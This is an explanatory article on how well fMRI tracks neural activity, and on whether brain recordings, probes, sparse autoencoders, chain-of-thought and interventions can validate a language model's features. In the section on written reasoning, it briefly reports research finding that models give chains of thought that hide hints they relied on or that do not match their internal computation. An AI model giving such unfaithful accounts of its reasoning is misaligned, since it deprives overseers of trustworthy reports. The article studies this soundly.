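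The new model predicts the blood signal from neural activity better because it has two inputs instead of one, but the scanner still gives only one output. A rise of 200 units could come from the middle region in the table during arousal or from many other combinations of N₊ and N₋. Under the old model, a researcher who knew the response curve could recover total firing from the scanner reading, but the new model requires further information, such as the proportion of each population in the region or a measure of the animal's arousal.

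Matteo Carandini, one of the study's senior researchers, goes further than the evidence when he says in the Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* that if a scan shows more blood flow, "we can now be sure it's due to neurons firing". The study measured blood volume in mice, not BOLD in people, and according to the paper's 2025 preprint, the simultaneous recordings came from the cortex and hippocampus. For most other regions, the team compared blood volume with neurons recorded at other times, so it could match only average responses. Firing could also predict blood volume well even if astrocytes or distant cells active at the same moments contributed to the change.

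Monkeys may have a comparable mixture. In their 2026 recordings at rest, Zaldivar and colleagues sorted neurons by spike shape. Neurons with narrow spikes, which are probably inhibitory cells with short-range connections, all correlated positively with the local fMRI signal. Of the neurons with broad spikes, about half correlated positively and half negatively. Nobody has yet shown that these groups correspond to the mouse populations, but averaging them would hide the difference in the same way.

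### Opposite changes in oxygen use

*BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) tested BOLD against the amount of oxygen that tissue consumes. Neurons need energy to signal, so oxygen use is a rough guide to how active they are, though less direct than an electrode recording. Forty people solved arithmetic problems and did an easy control task with letters. Thirty of them also recalled events from their own lives.

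The team calculated oxygen use from Fick's principle:

oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × fraction extracted

If oxygen use and blood flow rise by different amounts, the fraction of oxygen that the tissue extracts from the blood must change. Where BOLD increased during arithmetic, flow typically rose by 6.5 per cent and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent, so the fraction extracted fell by about 3 per cent (1.031/1.065 ≈ 0.97). BOLD rose because the blood left the tissue with more oxygen than before. If oxygen use rises more than flow, the tissue must extract a larger fraction, and BOLD falls even though the tissue is using more oxygen.

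Epp and colleagues found this in voxels whose BOLD signal rose during one task and fell during the other:

| Task | BOLD | Blood flow | Oxygen use | Implied change in fraction extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | +0.32% | +5.94% | +3.54% | −2.3% |
| Arithmetic | −0.29% | −0.47% | +1.68% | +2.2% |

A researcher with only the BOLD data would conclude that this tissue was more active than in the control task during memory and less active during arithmetic. It was more active during both, according to the oxygen estimate. The comparison uses the same voxels, so a permanent peculiarity of their blood vessels can't easily explain the difference.

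In about 40 per cent of voxels with a significant BOLD response, estimated oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to BOLD. For arithmetic, this was true of 31 per cent of the voxels where BOLD rose and 66 per cent of those where it fell. In a replication with 10 people that matched voxel sizes across the different scans, the figure was 40 per cent both where BOLD rose and where it fell. In the opposing voxels, tissue seemed to meet changes in demand mainly by extracting more or less oxygen, whereas elsewhere it relied on changes in blood flow.

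The Technical University of Munich's press release, *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025), goes well beyond the study's result. It equates oxygen use with brain activity, but the study recorded no neurons. It also takes a figure for voxels that responded significantly to particular tasks and applies it to all MRI signals.

The more serious objection is that the estimates are noisy. A 2026 reanalysis of data from 38 of the 40 people reproduced the basic finding, with opposite signs in about 35 per cent of responding voxels. But that count uses only the group average for each voxel and doesn't account for how much people differ. In the typical responding voxel, the standard deviation of the estimated change in oxygen use across people was 3.72 times the average change. With 38 people, the standard error is 3.72/√38 ≈ 0.60 of the average, which puts the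 average only about 1.7 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually require two or so before they trust the sign.

A count of voxels with opposite signs then includes disagreements caused only by noise. If oxygen use truly rises by 1 per cent in every voxel and the standard error is 2 per cent, the estimated change will be negative in 31 per cent of voxels by chance. In a separate simulation with moderate noise, about 40 per cent of voxels had opposite signs even though the underlying signals matched perfectly. A replication that uses the same method can repeat this error, so the results from the second group of 10 people don't rule it out.

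The reanalysis classified a voxel only if its change in oxygen use differed significantly from zero:

| BOLD response | Same direction | Opposite direction | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Fall | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |
| All | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |

For BOLD increases, nearly every voxel that could be classified agreed with the oxygen estimate, which removes most of the support for the claim that a rise in BOLD often accompanies a fall in oxygen use. For BOLD decreases, about nine in ten of the classifiable voxels disagreed, which supports Epp and colleagues on that point. The remaining 77.2 per cent are not evidence for either side, because a voxel without a significant change may have a real change in either direction that the method is too noisy to detect.

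Epp and colleagues' own regional averages, which are less noisy than single voxels, fit this reading. BOLD fell during arithmetic in nine clusters. Oxygen use didn't fall significantly in any of them and rose significantly in two, though the team did not correct these tests for the number of clusters. Oxygen use also rose significantly in four of the eight clusters where BOLD rose.

The two measurements also share an error. To reduce noise in single voxels, the team estimated the change in extraction partly from the BOLD signal itself. A random error that raises BOLD therefore lowers the estimate of extraction, and with it the estimate of oxygen use. With the study's scan settings and average tissue values, an error of 0.1 percentage points in BOLD shifts the oxygen estimate by roughly 0.6 per cent in the opposite direction. That is small compared with a real rise of 3 per cent, but it can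 flip the sign of an estimate close to zero. It also pushes the results towards the disagreement that the team was looking for.

Some earlier studies support Epp and colleagues' finding about BOLD decreases. They measured metabolism with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows an injected radioactive tracer and doesn't depend on BOLD, and also found regions where BOLD fell and metabolism did not. This seems to conflict with earlier recordings in monkeys, where a BOLD decrease in V1 came with a drop in firing. But the monkey recordings came from one visual area, while many of the human decreases were in the default mode network, a set of regions that is usually less active during demanding tasks. Inhibition also uses energy, so neurons could fire less without the tissue using less oxygen. Only electrode recordings from those human regions during the same tasks could show whether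 firing fell.

### A faulty proxy, an incomplete reference or a calibration that doesn't transfer

These disagreements need different remedies. BOLD is a faulty proxy when it changes without a matching change in the quantity researchers want to measure. Better electrodes would only confirm the mismatch, so researchers have to subtract the unwanted part of the blood signal or measure something else. The electrode reference is incomplete when BOLD responds to real activity that the electrodes missed or the analysis averaged away. More electrodes, or a better way of grouping the neurons, can restore the match. A calibration doesn't transfer when it is accurate in one condition but wrong in another, and researchers need new paired recordings in the second condition.

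| Disagreement | Most likely explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak link at single sites in cats | Incomplete reference | Averaging over several millimetres restored the link, although the spread of blood also limits precision |
| More firing and less BOLD for plaids | Calibration that doesn't transfer | A rule fitted to gratings would give the wrong direction |
| Blood volume rising before a trial | Faulty proxy for local activity | Neither spikes nor field potentials predicted it, and researchers could separate it from the visual response |
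| Weak correlation over time in resting rats | Undecided | Noise and undetected activity would both produce it |
| Apparent differences between regions in mice | Incomplete reference | Separating two populations of neurons largely explained them |
| BOLD decreases without lower oxygen use | Faulty proxy for oxygen use | PET studies found the same with an independent method |
| BOLD increases with lower oxygen use | Noise in the reference | Few such voxels remained after a test of statistical reliability |

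Whether a disagreement between electrodes and BOLD counts as a failure depends on what researchers want to know. For someone interested in gamma rhythms, the plaid experiment shows no failure, because BOLD followed gamma for both pictures. The rise in blood volume before a trial is a nuisance in a study of local visual responses, but it could be a useful signal in a study of arousal.

Separating the two populations of mouse neurons completed the reference, and a single rule then predicted BOLD from neural activity across regions. But in a person without electrodes, the mix of populations in a given voxel is still unknown, so a researcher can't run that rule backwards to infer which neurons fired.

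## Using brain recordings as the reference for a model's features

BOLD tracks neural activity imperfectly, but it could be a useful reference for a language model's features. If a pattern in the model's activations rises and falls with activity in a brain area that responds to place names, the pattern might represent a place. Researchers make such comparisons with an encoding model, an equation that predicts a brain response from properties of what a person hears or reads.

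### How an encoding model works

A person listens to a story in the scanner, and the researcher gives a language model the same story as text. For each word, the researcher takes the model's activations at one layer. An fMRI scanner often produces only one image every two seconds, so the researcher combines the activations of several words and delays them to allow for the slow blood response. A regression then finds the weights that best predict each voxel's signal:

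ŷ(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t)

Here ŷ is the predicted signal, the x's are the delayed activations and the w's are the weights. A layer may have thousands of activations, enough for an ordinary regression to fit the noise, so most researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They then predict the response to text they left out of the fitting, and correlate the prediction with the recording. This correlation is often called a brain score. The steps are the same with electrodes, but the signal is fast enough for researchers to use a separate time window for each word.

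In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) fitted encoding models to fMRI from three people, using 20 hours of stories. Many voxels scored above 0.7.

Even a perfect model can't predict the noise in a recording. The highest score it could reach is the noise ceiling, which researchers usually estimate by repeating the same text. By the earlier formula for noisy correlations, the ceiling is √R, where R is the reliability of the voxel's response. (A language model's activations contain no measurement noise, so their reliability is 1.)

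Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used recordings in which people heard each sentence three times. They mostly kept voxels in which the standard deviation of the signal was more than 0.4 times that of the noise. Averaging three presentations divides the variance of the noise by three, so a voxel at this threshold has

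R = 0.4² / (0.4² + 1/3) ≈ 0.32

and a ceiling of √0.32 ≈ 0.57. A score of 0.40 in that voxel would be 70 per cent of the ceiling.

Researchers can also estimate the ceiling from how closely different listeners' responses agree, as Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri did in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025). This method treats any response unique to one person as noise. With either method, a score near the ceiling shows that the activations can predict most of the repeatable response, but it doesn't show which activations matter or why.

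### Sparse features and voxels

Lepori and colleagues addressed the first of these problems by replacing the layer's activations with features from a sparse autoencoder. They used Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and 7-tesla fMRI recordings of eight people listening to 200 varied sentences. The main autoencoder had about 32,000 features, ordered so that the first ones captured the most general information.

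For each voxel, one regression selected a few features by setting most weights to zero, and a second fitted weights for the selected features. The second regression also included surprisal, a common measure of how hard a sentence is to process. Surprisal is the average of −log p over the tokens in the sentence, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the preceding text.

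About 18 features per voxel predicted the responses nearly as well as all 2,304 activations in the layer. Surprisal alone did as well as the features in voxels that responded more to difficult sentences, but the features improved the predictions a lot in voxels that distinguished abstract from concrete sentences. In 156 of 160 voxels that responded more to abstract sentences, 20 from each person, the regression selected a feature for locations and scenes, with a negative weight. In 144 of them, it selected a feature for emotions and relationships, with a positive weight.

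The features also helped to describe voxels that earlier research had left unexplained. A cluster of 32 such voxels responded to people-related content. The team searched 1,490 similar voxels for the same profile of ten features, without using their location in the brain. In the five people with enough matching voxels to analyse, 143 of the 178 matches were in an area that earlier studies associate with reasoning about other people's thoughts. Of the 86 voxels that the features predicted well but that had a different profile, only 20 were in that area. This agreement with anatomy makes it less likely that the features merely fitted noise.

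The regressions relied heavily on the most general features, the first 128, which make up 0.4 per cent of the total. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain and the model partly organise language in the same way, but they also mention a simpler possibility, that a voxel may register only broad distinctions because it averages over so many neurons. Even if a few of those neurons responded specifically to "Dallas", the voxel might respond about equally to every place name. Recordings from that voxel could then support labelling a feature "place", but not "Dallas".

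### Prediction from timing, word length and word frequency

A feature can also predict a voxel's activity because both correlate with a third property of the text. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes how models trained only on writing predicted activity in auditory cortex. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so the models' information about word length was enough to predict the brain's response to sound. When Toneva's group disrupted that information, the prediction disappeared.

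Timing can have a larger effect. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three datasets behind an influential claim that models which predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. Two were fMRI datasets, one from ten people reading passages and the other from five people listening to stories. The third came from five people who read sentences with electrodes on the surface of the cortex (electrocorticography, or ECoG).

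The original study assigned samples to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring moments resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that contained no language and only treated nearby moments as similar. With the random split, it predicted brain signals about as well as the language model GPT-2 XL, or better. When they held out whole passages, the dummy's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero. The choice of split also changed which layers seemed most brain-like. In the passage dataset, the layer scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.60 and −0.86.

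The team then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success simpler predictors could explain. They used the position of the words in the text and the rate at which words arrived. For the passages, they added static word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers in every context. The measure of overlap was

overlap = 1 − [R²(simple + model) − R²(simple)] / R²(model)

where R² is the share of variance that each set of predictors explains. If the simple predictors explain 9 per cent, GPT-2 XL 10 per cent and the two together 10.5 per cent, the overlap is 1 − 1.5/10 = 85 per cent. The actual figures were over 85 per cent for the passages, over 80 for the ECoG sentences and nearly 100 for the stories. GPT-2 XL with random weights also predicted brain responses to some extent, and position and word rate accounted for more than 98 per cent of that. Activations can therefore match the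 brain in a network that has learned nothing.

Overlap with static word vectors is less damaging, because those vectors carry word meanings. A feature for Dallas might share most of its predictive power with them and still represent Dallas. Position may also be more than a confound, since activity at many of the ECoG electrodes grows as a sentence's meaning builds up. Hadidi and colleagues add that they are not criticizing the whole field. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one had split the data at random. The sentences in Lepori and colleagues' experiment came in varied order, which should reduce the problem. Their features also outperformed a control that paired each response with the wrong sentence's features.

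Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, applied a wider set of controls to eight language models. Two of the three main datasets came from electrodes inside the skull, and the third came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and language property, 67 passed the controls, all of them from the electrode datasets.

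These results are weaker evidence against brain matches than they may seem. Averaged over participants, the raw correlations were only 0.006 and 0.003 for the electrodes and about zero for MEG, so the model predicted little even before it was compared with the controls. The rule was also strict, because the model had to beat the best control. If nine controls were as good as the model and their scores differed only through independent noise, the best of them would on average score about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the model. Jia's earlier *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) reported that none of 414 comparisons passed, but it used the same three main datasets, and 378 of the comparisons came from MEG.

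A language model's features can match fMRI recordings across much of the brain and still show little about how either system works. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Language models predicted activity in largely overlapping areas in all three languages. But vectors that used context did not consistently predict activity better than static ones, and the pattern of matches across the brain hardly changed from one model layer to the next. Yang and colleagues conclude that the match reflects stable information about words more than shared computation. However, they averaged the voxels into 416 regions, which could have hidden finer differences between layers.

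### Stories written to activate a brain area

Generative causal testing changes the text people read to test for causal effects rather than only correlations. Antonello and colleagues used their encoding models to predict each chosen voxel's response to a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words. A language model summarised the phrases with the highest predicted responses in a short explanation, such as "food preparation". The model then wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's explanation. The same three people read these stories in the scanner, and the team tested whether each voxel responded more to its own paragraph than to the others.

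Responses increased in 41 of 51 voxels. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. The explanations worked best where encoding models built from two different language models agreed about which phrases would activate the voxel.

The method could also separate some areas with similar responses. At first, paragraphs written for any one of three areas that respond to places also activated the other two, so the team wrote stories meant to activate only one area. This worked for the retrosplenial cortex, with location names, and for the parahippocampal place area, with unappetising foods. It failed for the third area because "spatial positioning and directions" activated all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* gives Tokyo and Connecticut as examples of the location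 names.

These experiments test claims about the brain. The researchers used the language model to generate hypotheses and write stories, then varied the text and measured the effect on blood flow. A successful test shows that location names activate the retrosplenial cortex, but not which of the model's features represents location names. The explanation could be right even if the encoding model had combined hundreds of features that individually have nothing to do with places. It also may not be the only correct explanation. Antonello and colleagues, for instance, doubt that a voxel labeled "birthdays" responds to birthdays in particular, and suggest social gatherings as a more plausible description.

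### From a brain match to a feature's meaning

Someone who wanted to use the brain as a reference for the Dallas feature could argue as follows:

1. The strength of the feature predicts a voxel's response to new text.
2. The voxel responds to place names.
3. The feature therefore carries information about place names.
4. The model therefore uses the feature to represent places.

The third step doesn't follow unless the correlations are high. If a is the correlation between feature and voxel, and b the correlation between voxel and place names, the correlation between feature and place names can be as low as

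ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If a and b are both 0.7 after correction for noise, this is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. The feature and place names could therefore be unrelated, with each correlating with a different part of the voxel's response.

Researchers don't need brain recordings to check whether the feature is stronger when the text contains a place name, because they have the text and every activation. Lepori and colleagues labelled their features this way, from the texts that activated them most, and then used the labels to interpret the voxels, so the features were the reference for the brain.

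One of their features shows how a label based on brain recordings could be wrong. The feature is active on the first token, where tokens are the pieces into which the model splits text. The team averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, so a strength of 30 on the first token and zero elsewhere becomes 3 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 2 in a sentence of 15. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a sentence had more tokens when the model had split more rare words into pieces. The feature was among the two that the regressions selected most often in the brain's language areas, presumably because those areas respond to rare words. A researcher who relied on the brain match might say the feature represents common words, although within the model it only marks the first token.

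The fourth step is harder to defend because two systems can carry the same information and use it differently. If an engineer changed a model so that every later layer ignored the Dallas feature, the feature's strength on each text would stay the same, and so would its brain score, but the feature could no longer affect the model's answers. A brain score, like a probe, therefore can't show that the model uses a feature, so researchers need an intervention to show that.

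*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns against concluding that the brain predicts upcoming words just because a model trained to predict the next word matches brain activity. In *Language Models* (2026), Antonello describes a reanalysis by Schönmann and colleagues of apparent evidence for such prediction. Brain activity had contained information about a word before the person heard it, but the reanalysis found the same effect in static word vectors and in a representation of the sound, neither of which predicts anything. This can happen because neighbouring words depend on one another, so "Statue of" carries information about "Liberty".

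Rahimi and colleagues compared whole explanation methods by how well they matched brain recordings. They tested four attribution methods, which estimate how much each earlier word influenced a model's next-word prediction, against fMRI from 147 people listening to stories. Two methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, predicted brain activity better than erasure, which removes a word and records how the output changes. Rahimi and colleagues suggest using brain alignment to judge how biologically plausible an explanation method is. But an explanation can be plausible as an account of the brain and still be wrong about the model. Erasure at least measures a real change in the model's output, and the listener's brain contains no information about that change. The scores were also highest in early auditory areas, where word length could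 produce a match.

The best evidence that brain matches matter to a model comes from *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026), which compared models trained to predict brain activity badly with similar models trained to keep the match. The models trained to predict badly did substantially worse on language tasks. In one comparison, which used the language model BERT and fMRI from people reading *Harry Potter*, the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they predicted words. The information that predicts brain activity therefore seems useful to a language model, but the experiment changed whole models, so it doesn't show what any one feature does.

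It is also hard to interpret a model feature that has no match in the brain recordings. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) found that brain scores during training mainly followed a model's command of grammar and levelled off early. Features that a model learns later could be important to its answers without improving its brain score.

### What simultaneous electrodes and fMRI would add

Paired recordings could show whether a match depends on the instrument. Suppose that neural activity at one site is a weighted sum of feature strengths, N(t) = Σ wⱼfⱼ(t), and that BOLD follows this activity through the usual response curve h. Then

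B(t) = Σ wⱼ (h * fⱼ)(t)

Because the weights are the same in both equations, a researcher could fit them to the electrode signal and then test them on BOLD in the surrounding voxel without refitting them.

| Electrode | BOLD nearby | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | The match doesn't depend on one instrument |
| No match | Match | The blood signal has another source, or the electrode missed the relevant neurons |
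| Match | No match | The response is too local or too brief for the voxel to register |
| No match | No match | The feature has no detectable counterpart at this site |

The second row matters because blood volume can rise in anticipation of a trial without a matching change in local neural activity. A feature that marks the start of each sentence might predict such a rise, and an electrode could show that nearby neurons did not follow the same pattern. The third row matters for a narrow feature, such as one for Dallas, which might match a few neurons but not the voxel's average.

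No published study seems to have tested a language model's features against electrodes and fMRI recorded at the same time. The closest is *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), which reports that training on fMRI helps to predict electrode recordings. This suggests that the two signals share some information about language, but better overall prediction doesn't show that a particular feature matches both signals at one site. Jia's comparison of electrodes with MEG can't show this either, because the datasets used different people and material.

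The experiment looks feasible, since Rashnavadi and colleagues have already recorded both signals simultaneously in people, although at rest rather than during a story. Separate sessions with the same story would be enough to compare average responses, because a language model produces the same activations each time it receives the same text. Only simultaneous recordings could show whether the two signals also vary together when the patient's attention drifts.

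Switching between electrodes and fMRI would not remove a confound in the text. Long words have more sounds, so a model feature that tracks word length could match activity in auditory cortex in both kinds of recording.

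## How a neural network differs from a brain as a thing to measure

Brain recordings can't show what a language model's features stand for, but researchers could still borrow the design of the experiment. They would replace the electrode and the scanner with two measurements of the same network, and use one to check the other. The case for this is an argument by analogy:

1. An electrode measures something closer to the brain's computation than BOLD does.
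2. The electrode and the scanner sample the same tissue.
3. If the two agree, researchers can trust fMRI in places where they have no electrode.
4. A neural network has a corresponding pair of measurements.
5. Researchers can therefore use that pair to validate an interpretability method.

The premises about brains hold with qualifications. Neurons signal with spikes and synaptic currents, so an electrode measures the computation more directly than an fMRI scanner, which detects changes in the blood. The electrodes and the scanner sample the same tissue only roughly, because even a good array isolates only a few dozen of the neurons in a voxel. The paired recording also justifies trusting fMRI only under similar conditions, since a rule fitted to gratings would have given the wrong direction for plaids.

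Even in the brain, pairing validates only a measurement of activity, and researchers need other experiments to find out what the activity means. A paired recording in a face patch can show that neurons fired more when BOLD rose, but not that the neurons represent faces or help the animal recognise them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists investigated those questions separately, by damaging, silencing or stimulating face-selective areas. Those experiments showed that the areas contribute to face perception, but did not establish what they compute.

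### Exact readings of unknown meaning

Measurement is the easy part of studying a neural network. If the proposed Dallas feature has a strength of 7.3 on some sentence, that figure contains no measurement error, so a second instrument would have none to reveal.

The brain and the network therefore pose different problems. In a scanner study, the researcher has an estimate of the neural activity and asks whether

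estimated N(t) ≈ true N(t)

An electrode can help to answer that. In a network, the researcher already has the true activations **a** and wants to establish two other things:

- meaning: **v** · **a** is high when the text mentions Dallas, and not when it mentions only Texas or American football
- role: changing **v** · **a** changes the model's answer in the way the explanation predicts

Neither follows from reading **a** more accurately. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand a language model's hardware, the matrix multiplications that turn its input into output, and the objective they trained it on, yet can't predict many of its abilities from these. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, adds that neuroscientists often attribute a puzzling result to a brain region they didn't record or a change in the animal's state.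 Researchers with a complete recording of a network can't attribute a result to something they didn't record, but they may still lack an explanation.

### Four candidate pairs

The premise that a network has a corresponding pair could still be true if some other comparison did the electrode's job. There are four plausible candidates:

| Pair | Reference | Is the reference independent? | What agreement would prove |
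|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and a probe's output | Labels that people gave the texts | Yes, if the test texts are new | A classifier can extract the labelled property from the layer |
| Activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction | The activations | No, because the autoencoder learned to copy them | The directions can rebuild the activations |
| Internal computation and written reasoning | Internal states, as another interpretability method describes them | Partly, because the text feeds back into the computation | The text fits the computation on that prompt, if the other method is right |
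| A feature and behaviour under intervention | The change in the model's output | Yes, if researchers did not choose the feature by that change | The feature affects the output under the conditions tested |

#### Probes and fMRI pattern analysis

A probe computes its output from the activations, so the activations can't also serve as its reference. Researchers can instead mark the probe right or wrong using labels they know independently, such as whether a sentence mentions Dallas.

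Neuroscientists used this method first. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces it to brain-imaging experiments of the early 2000s, and several groups applied it to artificial networks in 2016. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the fMRI version, multi-voxel pattern analysis, was meant to show what information brain activity contains as well as where activity rises or falls.

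*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the procedure in a simple case. People look at gratings at two angles while a scanner records BOLD. The researcher selects some voxels, perhaps from V1, and treats each trial as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. The researcher then trains a classifier on part of the data to find a boundary between the two sets of points, and tests it on the rest. Replacing the voxels with activations and the gratings with sentences turns this into a probe.

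Ritchie and colleagues reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if a classifier can extract information from neural activity, the activity probably represents that information. Classifiers can identify the angle of a grating from fMRI activity in V1, where neurons respond to angle. But voxels are too coarse to separate the small columns of cells that respond most to different angles, and researchers disagree about what the classifier uses instead. It could be a slight imbalance in the cells each voxel contains, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or the response to the edges of the picture.

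The failure is clearer for motion. Classifiers extract the direction of motion more reliably from V1 than from the area called V5 or MT+. Yet most cells in MT+ signal direction, while fewer than half of V1's neurons are sensitive to motion, so ranking the two areas by classifier accuracy would put them in the wrong order.

Probes have no voxels to blur the signal, but researchers still don't know which information a probe exploits. If each layer of a network depends only on the layer before it, information theory guarantees that

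I(Y; layer 1) ≥ I(Y; layer 2) ≥ I(Y; layer 3) …

where I is how much a layer's activations reveal about a property Y. A classifier of unlimited complexity could therefore find Y in the first layer at least as well as in any later one, even if the network does all the relevant work later. Neuroscientists call the equivalent mistake "decoding from the retina". The signals in the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but the retina doesn't recognise objects.

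Most researchers respond by restricting the probe to a weighted sum. Ivanova and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation of what the next stage of processing could extract, though most steps between layers are nonlinear. A simple probe can still mislead. In one experiment they cite, probes recovered a property that could not have helped with the task, because researchers had inserted it at random into half of the inputs.

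Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to separate true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. They conclude that the model determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers, even when it goes on to give a wrong answer. The probe's accuracy supports only part of this conclusion, because a probe can't show that later layers use the information it extracts.

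#### Reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct a network's activations, so its output will resemble them. They usually measure the match by explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder that explains much of the variance has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions.

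The autoencoders had found almost exclusively the most frequent features. Common features contribute most of the variance, so an autoencoder can miss thousands of rare features and still reconstruct the activations well. It would probably miss a feature for Dallas, which most texts never mention. In a real language model, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary ones. A close reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features.

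#### Written reasoning as an indirect signal

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who can see only the text is in a similar position to a researcher with a scanner and no electrode, because the text is an indirect sign of a hidden computation. This pair, the computation and the text, is the closest of the four to electrodes and fMRI. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) similarly compares the content of a model's internal states with that of its text as an answer progresses. On the TruthfulQA question set, the two followed more similar trends when the reasoning was faithful, particularly near the end.

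Unlike the BOLD signal, a model's written reasoning is part of the process it is supposed to reveal. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so the text can affect the answer. Researchers can therefore insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, a test that has no equivalent in fMRI.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. But the review also describes models that frequently base an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and models that keep writing reasoning long after the answer has stopped changing.

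Researchers must also interpret a model's computation before they can compare it with the text the model writes, because activations are not in words. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes cases in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a plausible chain of reasoning in support of a given answer, while an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which, indicated a different computation. The graph is itself the output of an interpretability method. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses another such method, sparse autoencoders, to identify internal representations and test whether answers given with and without written reasoning depend on the same ones.

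If the text and the graph disagree, either could be wrong. Electrode recordings need processing too, but a neuroscientist can count a neuron's spikes without first deciding what they mean.

#### Features and behaviour under intervention

An intervention gives the strongest evidence of the four, because its result can't be due to a property of the text that merely occurs alongside the feature. If setting the Dallas feature to zero changes the answer, the answer depends on that feature in that prompt.

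Hu and colleagues call this causal relevance and distinguish it from causal role. Removing the feature could spoil the answer whether it identifies the city or only signals that the question is about a place in the United States. Ivanova and colleagues give a related example, in which removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm a language model even if the model doesn't process parts of speech until several layers later.

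The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Suddenly silencing a song area in the brains of zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but permanent damage to the same area caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream, which made the area seem more essential than it was. In neural networks, the effect can instead understate a component's importance. After researchers disable attention heads, the components that move information between words, later components can partly compensate for the loss.

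Combining interventions can reveal what a single one would miss. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a motor area found in both halves of the mouse brain, where activity before a movement predicts which movement the mouse will make. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

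A researcher could test the Dallas explanation in a similar way. Setting the Dallas feature to zero should weaken the Texas feature and stop the model from answering Austin. Restoring only the Texas feature should then bring that answer back. Neither change should affect the answer to a question about Miami. A feature that only signalled an American place would be unlikely to pass all these tests.

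However, researchers can't test every combination of components. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets to switch off, which is about a million for 20 parts and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites proofs that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of parts. It also warns of localisation illusions, in which an intervention wrongly ties a function to one part of a network.

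An intervention can therefore validate a claim about behaviour, but it is an experiment on the network, not a second measurement of it. If premise 4 means a pair like the electrode and the scanner, in which one measurement checks the other, none of the candidates satisfies it.

### What researchers can do with a network

The same differences that weaken the analogy make networks much easier to study. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists several advantages. Researchers can record every artificial neuron without noise, for as many inputs as they like. They can also return to the same neurons later, whereas a probe can't stay in an animal's brain indefinitely. They know every connection in the network and its strength, while even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show the strengths. Different laboratories can also study the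 same network, but each animal's brain is different.

Most of the obstacles to paired recording in a brain don't apply to a neural network. Because a network repeats its activations exactly for the same input, two measurements of it don't have to be simultaneous. They can also cover exactly the same neurons, and neither has noise that could affect the other.

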